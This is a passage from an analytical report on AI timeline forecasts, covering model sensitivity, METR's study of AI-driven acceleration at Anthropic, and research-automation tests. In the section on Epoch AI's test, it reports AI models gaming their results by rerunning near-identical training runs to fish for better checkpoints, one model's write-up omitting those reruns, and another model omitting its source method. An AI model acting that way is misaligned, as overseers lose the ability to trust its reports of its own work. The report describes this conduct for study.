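| Research taste | Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last instead of 30% less time | Little effect on the AC; the step from a SAR to a Superintelligent AI Researcher takes 30 months instead of 15 |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | From 3.6 to 0.4 | No effect until AI does the research; a thousandfold gain in software then takes 25 years instead of two months |

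Cutting 1.5 months from each of 12.6 doublings would by itself save 19 months, but the model's date moved by four years. The rest of the difference probably arises because the slower trend continues past 2029, when compute and staff grow more slowly and each doubling takes longer. This slowdown also helps to explain METR's 2049 date, since eighteen doublings of 5.5 months each would otherwise end in 2034. An assumption that delays the AC a little can therefore end up delaying it a lot if it pushes the AC into those years.

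Research taste and $r$ come last because the table mostly concerns the date of automated coding, but they would come first for the intelligence explosion. The last row uses the growth equation from earlier, with $\lambda=0.6$, a fixed stock of chips and software progress becoming eight times as fast when AI takes over the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a range of 2 to 32 for that speed-up. At the central $r$ of 1.2, the same thousandfold gain takes 15 months if the speed-up is twofold and less than one month if it is 32-fold. The range for $r$ has a greater effect, mainly because progress fades at low values.

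METR's eight-parameter model doesn't use the growth factor. Its most important inputs are $\beta$, the difficulty of finding new ideas, and $1/v$, the slowness of automation. Even $\beta=0.9$, near the top of its range, only moves the median date for 99% automation to 2034. Changing $1/v$ alone moves the median into 2036 only if $1/v$ is above 3.6. At 3.6, effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. The relative importance of labour and compute has surprisingly little effect on the date, because both inputs are growing fast.

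### One input at a time, or all together

Changing inputs one at a time can make a forecast look more certain than it is. In the rising-pace example, the three changes add 0.16, 0.68 and 0.60 years when made separately, or 1.4 years in total. When made together, they add 2.6 years, bringing the wait to 3.9 years. Doubling the distance adds two months on its own, but a year once the pace is lower and rises more slowly.

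The alternative is to draw every input at random from its plausible range, run the model and repeat thousands of times. This gives a spread of dates, and the median date can differ from the one the model gives when every input is set to its own median. Suppose a forecast has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or four years. The total is four years if both stages take their median time, but the median total across the nine possible combinations is five years.

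A spread of dates doesn't show which input caused it, so modellers usually need to test the effect of each input as well. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's model, includes 10,000 joint samples and a separate analysis of each parameter's importance. METR's sensitivity test combines the two approaches by fixing one input at a series of values while drawing the others at random. The effect of $\beta$ is then averaged over many combinations of the other inputs, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary set of central guesses.

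Forecasters who sample inputs jointly still have to judge which ones are correlated. METR draws its original inputs independently, but in the AI Futures Model, research taste tends to improve quickly in simulations where AI's coding ability does. In 35% of the December simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, taste alone accelerated progress at least as strongly as in the original *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% overall. If the forecasters are right about this link, an early superhuman coder is also evidence for a fast intelligence explosion, but that connection is much weaker if the inputs are independent.

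### Biological anchors

Joint sampling can't reveal uncertainty about an input that the modeller has fixed at one value. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" shows how much this can matter. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The estimates used several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computing power of a human brain and the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected the growth of effective compute and got a median date of about 2050.

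The largest error was in the growth rate, though much of the criticism was about the anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain and 200% to a 59,000-fold one. Cotra had started from the OpenAI finding on image recognition that Davidson also used, which implies about 70% a year. She lowered that figure because a narrow test with a clear target might be unusually easy to improve on. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

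Suppose that reaching the goal required a trillion times more effective compute than AI had in 2020. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate the increase would take 22 years. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress raises growth to 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 13 years. Correcting the estimate of physical compute growth as well raises growth to 10.7-fold and shortens the wait to 12 years. Davidson's model used growth rates similar to Cotra's, so updating its inputs also brought its date forward a lot.

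Changing the anchors has much less effect. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that can plan over hours to days, barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute AGI requires is the hard part. This is fair, because comparing the anchors with each other can't show whether they are all wrong. But if the requirement were a million times higher, growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover the difference in about six years, and a mistake about the growth rate can shift the date by more than that.

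Cotra let readers change the inputs and discussed which ones mattered most, but the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified a likely reason. The model used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress, so its range of dates was too narrow.

### The first *AI 2027* model

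The April 2025 model behind *AI 2027* had the same weakness. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to a curve in which every doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The model included no uncertainty about that 10% or the 15-minute starting horizon.

On that curve, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, all future doublings together take at most $4.5/0.1=45$ months. titotal pointed out that this limit doesn't depend on AI's starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

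The median, however, moved to 2035, because the test affected the model's two main curves very differently. Starting 60 billion times lower adds about 36 doublings. With a ten-year target and no AI help, that delays arrival by eight months on the accelerating curve, but by more than 13 years on the other curve if every doubling takes 4.5 months. So the criticism is right about the accelerating curve, which produced the early peak, but the model as a whole did respond to its starting point.

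titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI help had added only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced most of this mismatch to a bug, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, \$500 each. Fixing the bug moved the median by nine months. With all the corrections, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

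The AI Futures Project kept the accelerating curve and said it should have given the curve more than the original weight of about 45%. It also argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, and that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but the dates still aren't robust, because a 30% chance by the end of 2027 depends heavily on a curve that the data can neither confirm nor exclude.

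In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) called for independent researchers to test influential models in this way, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes.

### *AI 2027* compared with events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities in their AI 2027 scenario had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%.

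The individual results behind the average varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly above the predicted \$18 billion. Its valuation reached \$500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

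The overall score also depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category averages, but anyone grading their own forecast has some freedom to choose which average to use.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

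These dates assume that every part of the scenario runs slow by the same proportion. This is like cutting the starting pace from 2 to 1.3 in the six-year example, which makes the wait 1.5 times as long. The 2025 results are good evidence about the starting pace, and they count against the scenario having been wildly too fast. They are weak evidence about how much AI progress speeds up further progress, because AI contributed little to AI research at the time.

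In the same example, a weaker feedback loop could easily go unnoticed in early grades. If the pace rises half as quickly as predicted, progress after six months is still 89% of the predicted amount, but the milestone arrives 48% later. Results from late 2026, including the METR report that surprised the forecasters in November, test the feedback better because AI was helping much more by then.

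## How far AI had sped up AI research by late 2026

In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Greenblatt, who follows AI progress closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) METR's conclusion combines three separate claims, any of which could be wrong: that progress sped up, that the faster pace will last, and that AI caused the speed-up.

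### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free AI usage for the analysis. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

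The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained AECI points between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have gained them since.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
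| The same with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including secret evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

Taken at face value, the main estimate means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale is a bigger problem, because an index like this has no natural unit. If a new model solves 80% of a benchmark and the previous one solved 60%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are than the others. So METR has to assume how difficulty is spread across tasks, and reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's models also now solve most of the tasks in its benchmarks, which leaves fewer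 hard ones to tell the newest models apart.

METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one.

The estimate is also the recent pace divided by the earlier pace, so it depends equally on both. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was 25% higher than METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

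Most of the team settled on a speed-up factor of about two for "well-specified tasks", meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. The data are fairly good evidence of some speed-up on such tasks, since even the least favourable analysis gives a factor above 1, but they are much weaker evidence of its size. A milestone that would take six years at the old pace would take 4.6 years at 1.3 times that pace and two years at three times, assuming no further speed-up.

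### One jump or a faster pace

The earlier sign of a speed-up was Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend in the spring. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned to the trend, so Mythos could have been a single unusual model. Mowshowitz accepts that one can still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

A year of data can hardly distinguish a one-off jump from a faster pace. If one company makes a year of progress at the old pace plus a one-off gain worth 0.9 years, it ends the year in the same place as a company moving steadily at 1.9 times the old pace. The difference appears the following year, when the first company makes one year of progress at the old pace and the second makes another 1.9 years' worth.

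METR's newest data points come from unreleased models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and they make a lasting change look more likely. Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at about 1.7, in the documentation for one of its Haiku models, and adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. The new data points are the best evidence against a one-off jump, but for now they are also the hardest to check, because outsiders can't test the models.

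### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of that size requires a labour uplift of nearly 4x.

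Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, says the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers go faster.

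Publishing all the evidence might still not settle the matter. METR found that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff had not agreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

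Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the confidential version gave a central estimate just below twofold, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the private figures for one of the company's leading indicators. This agreement is only modest evidence that the estimates are right, because METR and Anthropic used much of the same data.

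The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a warning threshold, which the company crosses when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

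### Whether extra experiments explain it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in *experiment* compute. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its old trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI help. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's experiment compute almost certainly did rise above trend, because faster researchers get more out of each chip they are given.

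Tadepalli works out the consequences in a later post, which Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises. Suppose AI makes researchers $L$ times as fast and the company raises experiment compute by the same factor. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of $L^{0.55}\times L^{0.45}$, so on a log scale AI help accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI, which gives 44% for AI help, 36% for extra experiments and 20% for everything else.

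The calculation assumes that extra compute costs no more per chip than the compute the company already has. Tadepalli admits this is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and paying customers. If the cost of one more chip rises in proportion to $C^{\gamma}$, a company that keeps adding chips until the last one is only just worth its cost will choose

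$$C=L^{\,0.55/(0.55+\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this gives Tadepalli's case, in which compute rises as much as labour does. The table shows the split at other values.

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip with each doubling of compute | AI help's part of the combined effect | AI help's share of the whole acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
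| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli stresses the bottom row, where AI help makes up about 80% of the combined effect. That would require the cost of a chip to rise 2.5-fold with every doubling, and it would mean Anthropic had made less than a third of the adjustment that would otherwise be best. He finds that implausible a year into the acceleration. But the second row weakens his headline claim, because a rise of only 15% per doubling brings AI's share back up to half, and some increase seems likely with chips this scarce.

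Other errors would lower AI's share. If labour's exponent is one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, and chip costs don't rise, AI's share would be 27%. Overall, a share of around half is more reasonable than 80%, provided that Anthropic did expand its experiments faster than before.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its compute for experiments has grown. You estimates that the company's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was \$433 million. But that total also covers training models and serving customers, and it doesn't show whether experiments took a growing share. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between improving models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing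 how companies allocate their compute. A record of experiment compute going back to 2024 would largely settle whether Tadepalli's objection is right.

Part of the dispute is about how much progress to credit to AI. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made its researchers faster, it is fair to credit AI with the extra progress, and Tadepalli suspects that METR did so. But a forecast still needs to separate the effect of AI from the effect of larger experiments, because a company will move only so many chips from other uses to experiments. After that, its experiments can grow no faster than its total supply of compute, however good its AI becomes.

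### What researchers' answers imply

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji to report how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average reached 12-fold in October, far more than either side's argument requires, though METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold uplift would nearly triple the overall pace, which is well above METR's central estimate. Ideas getting harder to find, as Cotra points out, would account for some of the difference.

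Tadepalli tests such figures by asking what else a company would give up to keep its AI. He assumes that a team's effective speed rises with the square root of its size, so a sevenfold uplift is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. The same uplift is equivalent to having $7^{0.55/0.45}\approx11$ times as much experiment compute, so Anthropic should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute. At the 12-fold uplift from the polls, it should prefer losing 99% of its researchers or 95% of its experiment compute. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to any of these trades.

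OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, those answers imply uplifts of

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{0.45/0.55}\approx1.34\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac{1}{0.6}\right)^{0.5}\approx1.29.$$

An uplift of about 1.3 makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The two answers are close, which is mildly reassuring about the method.

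But the survey compares two AI models, while labour uplift is measured against working without AI. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was already useful. If it had made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total labour uplift would be about two and overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's internal models may also be more helpful than OpenAI's. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by a lot.

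These corrections fall far short of closing the gap between 1.3 and 12, so at least one set of answers must be badly wrong. The Slack polls are more likely to be wrong. Tadepalli wrote an analysis in eight hours that he thinks would have taken a full working week without AI, and says he might be tempted to report a fivefold uplift based on that work alone. He also suspects that people who readily say "12 times" would hesitate to say that they are 1,100% more productive. METR had raised similar concerns about an earlier Anthropic survey, including how the company framed the question and how coarse the possible answers were.

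*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's attempt to repeat its early-2025 experiment with newer tools produced unreliable data. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't measure how long a task took when a developer ran several AI agents at once. The METR pilot described earlier, which compared two Claude models, avoids the refusals by giving everyone an AI.

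A fairly modest uplift would be enough to explain METR's result if experiment compute also rose above its old trend. Without that rise, a 1.7-fold acceleration requires an uplift of nearly four. If experiment compute is double the trend level, an uplift of just over two is enough, which is close to the corrected figure for OpenAI. Both uplift figures should be somewhat higher because ideas get harder to find.

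### Google DeepMind's return

If AI help now determines how fast a company progresses, the companies with the best internal models should pull ahead. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recent results count against this. Six months earlier, the best public indication of its progress was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was far behind Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Tadepalli had dismissed DeepMind as a contender. By November, its Gemini 4 models were competitive again. DeepMind's published results on automating research also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

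If Anthropic and OpenAI are moving at twice the old pace, DeepMind must have moved even faster for a while to gain ground on them. Either DeepMind gets as much help from AI as they do, or other things, such as its large supply of chips, can matter just as much. Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers already know which approaches work. And the comparison covers only released models. Tadepalli grants that Anthropic and OpenAI probably still have better ones in-house. DeepMind's gains are therefore decent evidence that getting more help from AI doesn't yet guarantee that a company stays ahead, but weak evidence about how much AI is helping.

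### Tests of AI doing the research itself

METR's study covers people working with AI. Two tests from October 2026 measure how well AI does research with little or no human help, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to have AI rediscover a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable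 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that luck would produce a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Even with a useless method, the best of ten runs typically scores about one and a half standard deviations above the method's average. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, so people had to check everything by hand.

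In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AIs design experiments and interpret the results, which is one part of research taste. They wrote eight new problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and gave each AI 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The AI described the experiments it wanted, and a separate coding agent ran them. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same rules with the same coding agent but without AI advice. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard.

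Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An efficiency of two means that the AI matched the expert's final score in half the computing time. A run with Opus 5.5 cost \$282 on average, and an expert's run cost \$9,123. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This acceleration began close to when AECI changed, and these data come from outside Anthropic.

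| | Epoch AI's test | TasteVal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Invent a training method that beats a strong existing one | Get the best score on a set problem |
| Computing time per attempt | 3,000 hours | 40 hours |
| Work done by the AI under test | Everything from the idea to the write-up | Planning experiments and interpreting results |
| Human standard | A successful published method | The best of at least two expert attempts |
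| Best result | 15% of the human method's gain | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

Both results can be true because TasteVal rewards combining known methods well, while Epoch's test required a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and none had a component that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything in their 40 hours either, so a model could beat them without inventing anything.

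The comparison also measures Sol against SDPO, a human idea that worked well enough to publish, and leaves out the many human ideas that failed that year. Plenty of good research teams would fall short of SDPO with 3,000 hours of computing, so Sol's 15% doesn't mean that it is 15% as good as a researcher. Epoch has also tried only one invention so far.

The newer models in TasteVal explain little of the gap, because Claude Fable 5.1 took both tests. In TasteVal it was 1.7 times as efficient as the expert, though the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.8. In Owen and Bye's test it tried to rebuild SDPO, apparently drawing on its training data, but gave up after several bad results and fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra did best by basing its method on a partial version of SDPO, which its write-up didn't mention, but it also failed to match the original. So the models have trouble both coming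 up with good ideas and carrying them out over a long project.

AI models commonly seem to be weak at judging whether a result is real. In the strongest human runs in TasteVal, the experts first measured how much scores vary by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This does less harm in TasteVal, where the scoring is clean, than it would in real research, where people often have to build their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts were never tested with the scoring method hidden.

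The three-month doubling time is for efficiency. TasteVal's other main measure, the quality of the final result, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Near the human level, a small gain in quality can produce a large gain in efficiency, because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. If each doubling of computing time adds 10% to the score at that stage, a model that finishes 10% above the expert will have reached the expert's final score in half the time, which makes it twice as efficient. Models are also improving more slowly at predicting how experiments will turn out. They have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

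Making experiments more efficient speeds up research in the same way as adding experiment compute. If AI made all of a company's experiments 2.3 times as efficient, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. This estimate is optimistic because real projects are messier, use thousands of chips in parallel, and still need somebody to choose the problem.

AI can speed up a company without inventing anything, as long as people supply the ideas and AI tests and refines them. The staff METR interviewed described roughly this arrangement. They said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but they saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

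How much the arrangement can speed up research depends on whether AI's research taste keeps improving at the rate measured by TasteVal. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that rate into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better taste alone could sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that taste improves as fast in a leading company's research as it does on eight tidy problems.

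## Dates forecast in November 2026 and the objections to them

Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward again. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates are the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Now all of them think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

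They infer from METR's estimates that AI help alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. The *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach that level until about April 2027, so events are five months ahead of it on this one measure.

### Six ways to date a superhuman researcher

The update uses five simple calculations and one large model. The methods marked "faster steady" leave out any further speed-up from automation.

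| Method | Pace assumed | Date for a SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent gains in research taste in a straight line | Faster steady | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Faster steady | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Faster steady | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | Each point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
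| Davidson's toy model | Rising | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | Rising | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is a cut-down version of the AI Futures Model. Suppose AI's taste is now one standard deviation below the median human researcher's and improves by a third of a standard deviation a month. The best researcher in a thousand is about three standard deviations above the median, so AI gets there in a year, around September 2027. At half that speed it would take until autumn 2028. Most of the change in this forecast therefore comes from the higher recent pace, and none of it requires progress to accelerate further. (The update's two dates differ because one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs and the other doesn't.)

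The labour uplift method gives the latest date. Like Lifland and colleagues' August update, it assumes that the part of the uplift that AI adds doubles at regular intervals, which may be too cautious near full automation. But the starting figure comes from staff reports, which probably overstate the uplift. If the true uplift is 4 instead of the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October, the part that AI adds is 3 instead of 11. With Kokotajlo's August doubling time of five months, this delays the date by about nine months, to spring 2029.

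The automation method starts from a chart that Anthropic published in September. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches 99% in June 2027 and 99.9% in October 2027. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. It also depends heavily on what "leads" means, because work that Claude leads may still involve human researchers, and a SAR has to do without them.

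For the ECI method, Lifland and colleagues infer that each recent ECI point has multiplied AI's contribution to software research, or uplift, by more than earlier points did, and they assume that this factor will keep rising linearly. A constant factor of 1.15 would raise uplift fourfold over ten points, while a factor that started at 1.15 and rose by 0.01 with each point would raise it almost sixfold. The method gives a date of December 2027 if staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate. The date moves to July if AI was hardly helping a year ago, because the factor must then have risen more steeply to produce today's speed-up.

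If there is a software intelligence explosion, Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year. A SAR would have to come before that, which puts it in 2027. The forecast gives no reason to expect such an explosion.

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate of the acceleration or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, so an error in either would change several of the forecast dates.

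### The acceleration the model had considered unlikely

In August, with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the AI Futures Model's simulations had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The other forecasters' inputs gave even lower chances. Lifland and colleagues made the February 2027 forecast by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

The runs they kept are unusual. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. From that level, with automation still speeding things up, a SAR is only months away. The October tests described earlier partly support this. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than human experts did, but no model came up with a new method.

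Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only the runs in which AI help had sped up progress both 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November. That made the dates later, because AI help was growing even faster than this in most of the runs they had selected on the November figure alone.

Filtering assumes that the model is sound and the measurement exact, but a 1.7-fold acceleration had only a 4% chance under the model, which casts doubt on both. Suppose someone in August was 80% confident in the model and 20% confident in an alternative that made this acceleration 20% likely. The result lowers their confidence in the model to 44%. Or suppose they trust the model completely, but think a study like METR's would find a 1.7-fold acceleration 70% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't. They should then put the chance that the acceleration is real at only 23%.

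I therefore give the February date less weight than the simpler ones. Lifland and colleagues seem to agree that something is wrong with the model. They looked for the cause in its parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion, and their overall forecast for a SAR is "in 2027", without naming a month.

They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35 to 65%. That requires a very quick step from SAR to TED-AI. If a SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, a 35% chance of TED-AI means that a SAR arriving that year has a 50% chance of leading to TED-AI before the year ends, and a 65% chance of TED-AI raises that to more than 90%. In December 2025, Lifland had expected two years between automated coding and superintelligence.

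### What other forecasters expect

Cotra's post about the METR report is subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The subtitle describes where a trend leads, and Cotra gives no probability for it.

Such a trend is very sensitive to small measurement errors, as the figures in the AI Futures update show. AI help made progress 20% faster than the old pace in May and 70% faster in November, a 3.5-fold increase in the speedup. If the speedup keeps growing at that rate, the next twelve months will contain about 4.1 years of progress at the old pace, compared with 1.7 if it stays at 70%. But nobody can measure AI help accurately enough to tell 20% from 30%, and if the May figure was really 30%, the total falls from 4.1 years to 2.8.

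Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development doesn't slow. He gave this estimate in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*. He means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of competing with or controlling it. His reasons include METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano's milestone is harder to reach than TED-AI, so his forecast is at least as aggressive as the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range.

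Patel, who hosts the podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls the second milestone superintelligence, but it is close to what this report calls TED-AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a discussion with Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10 to 20% chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil describes such an explosion as a feedback loop that runs on a fixed supply of chips, with little new real-world data, and might bring ten years of progress in six months.

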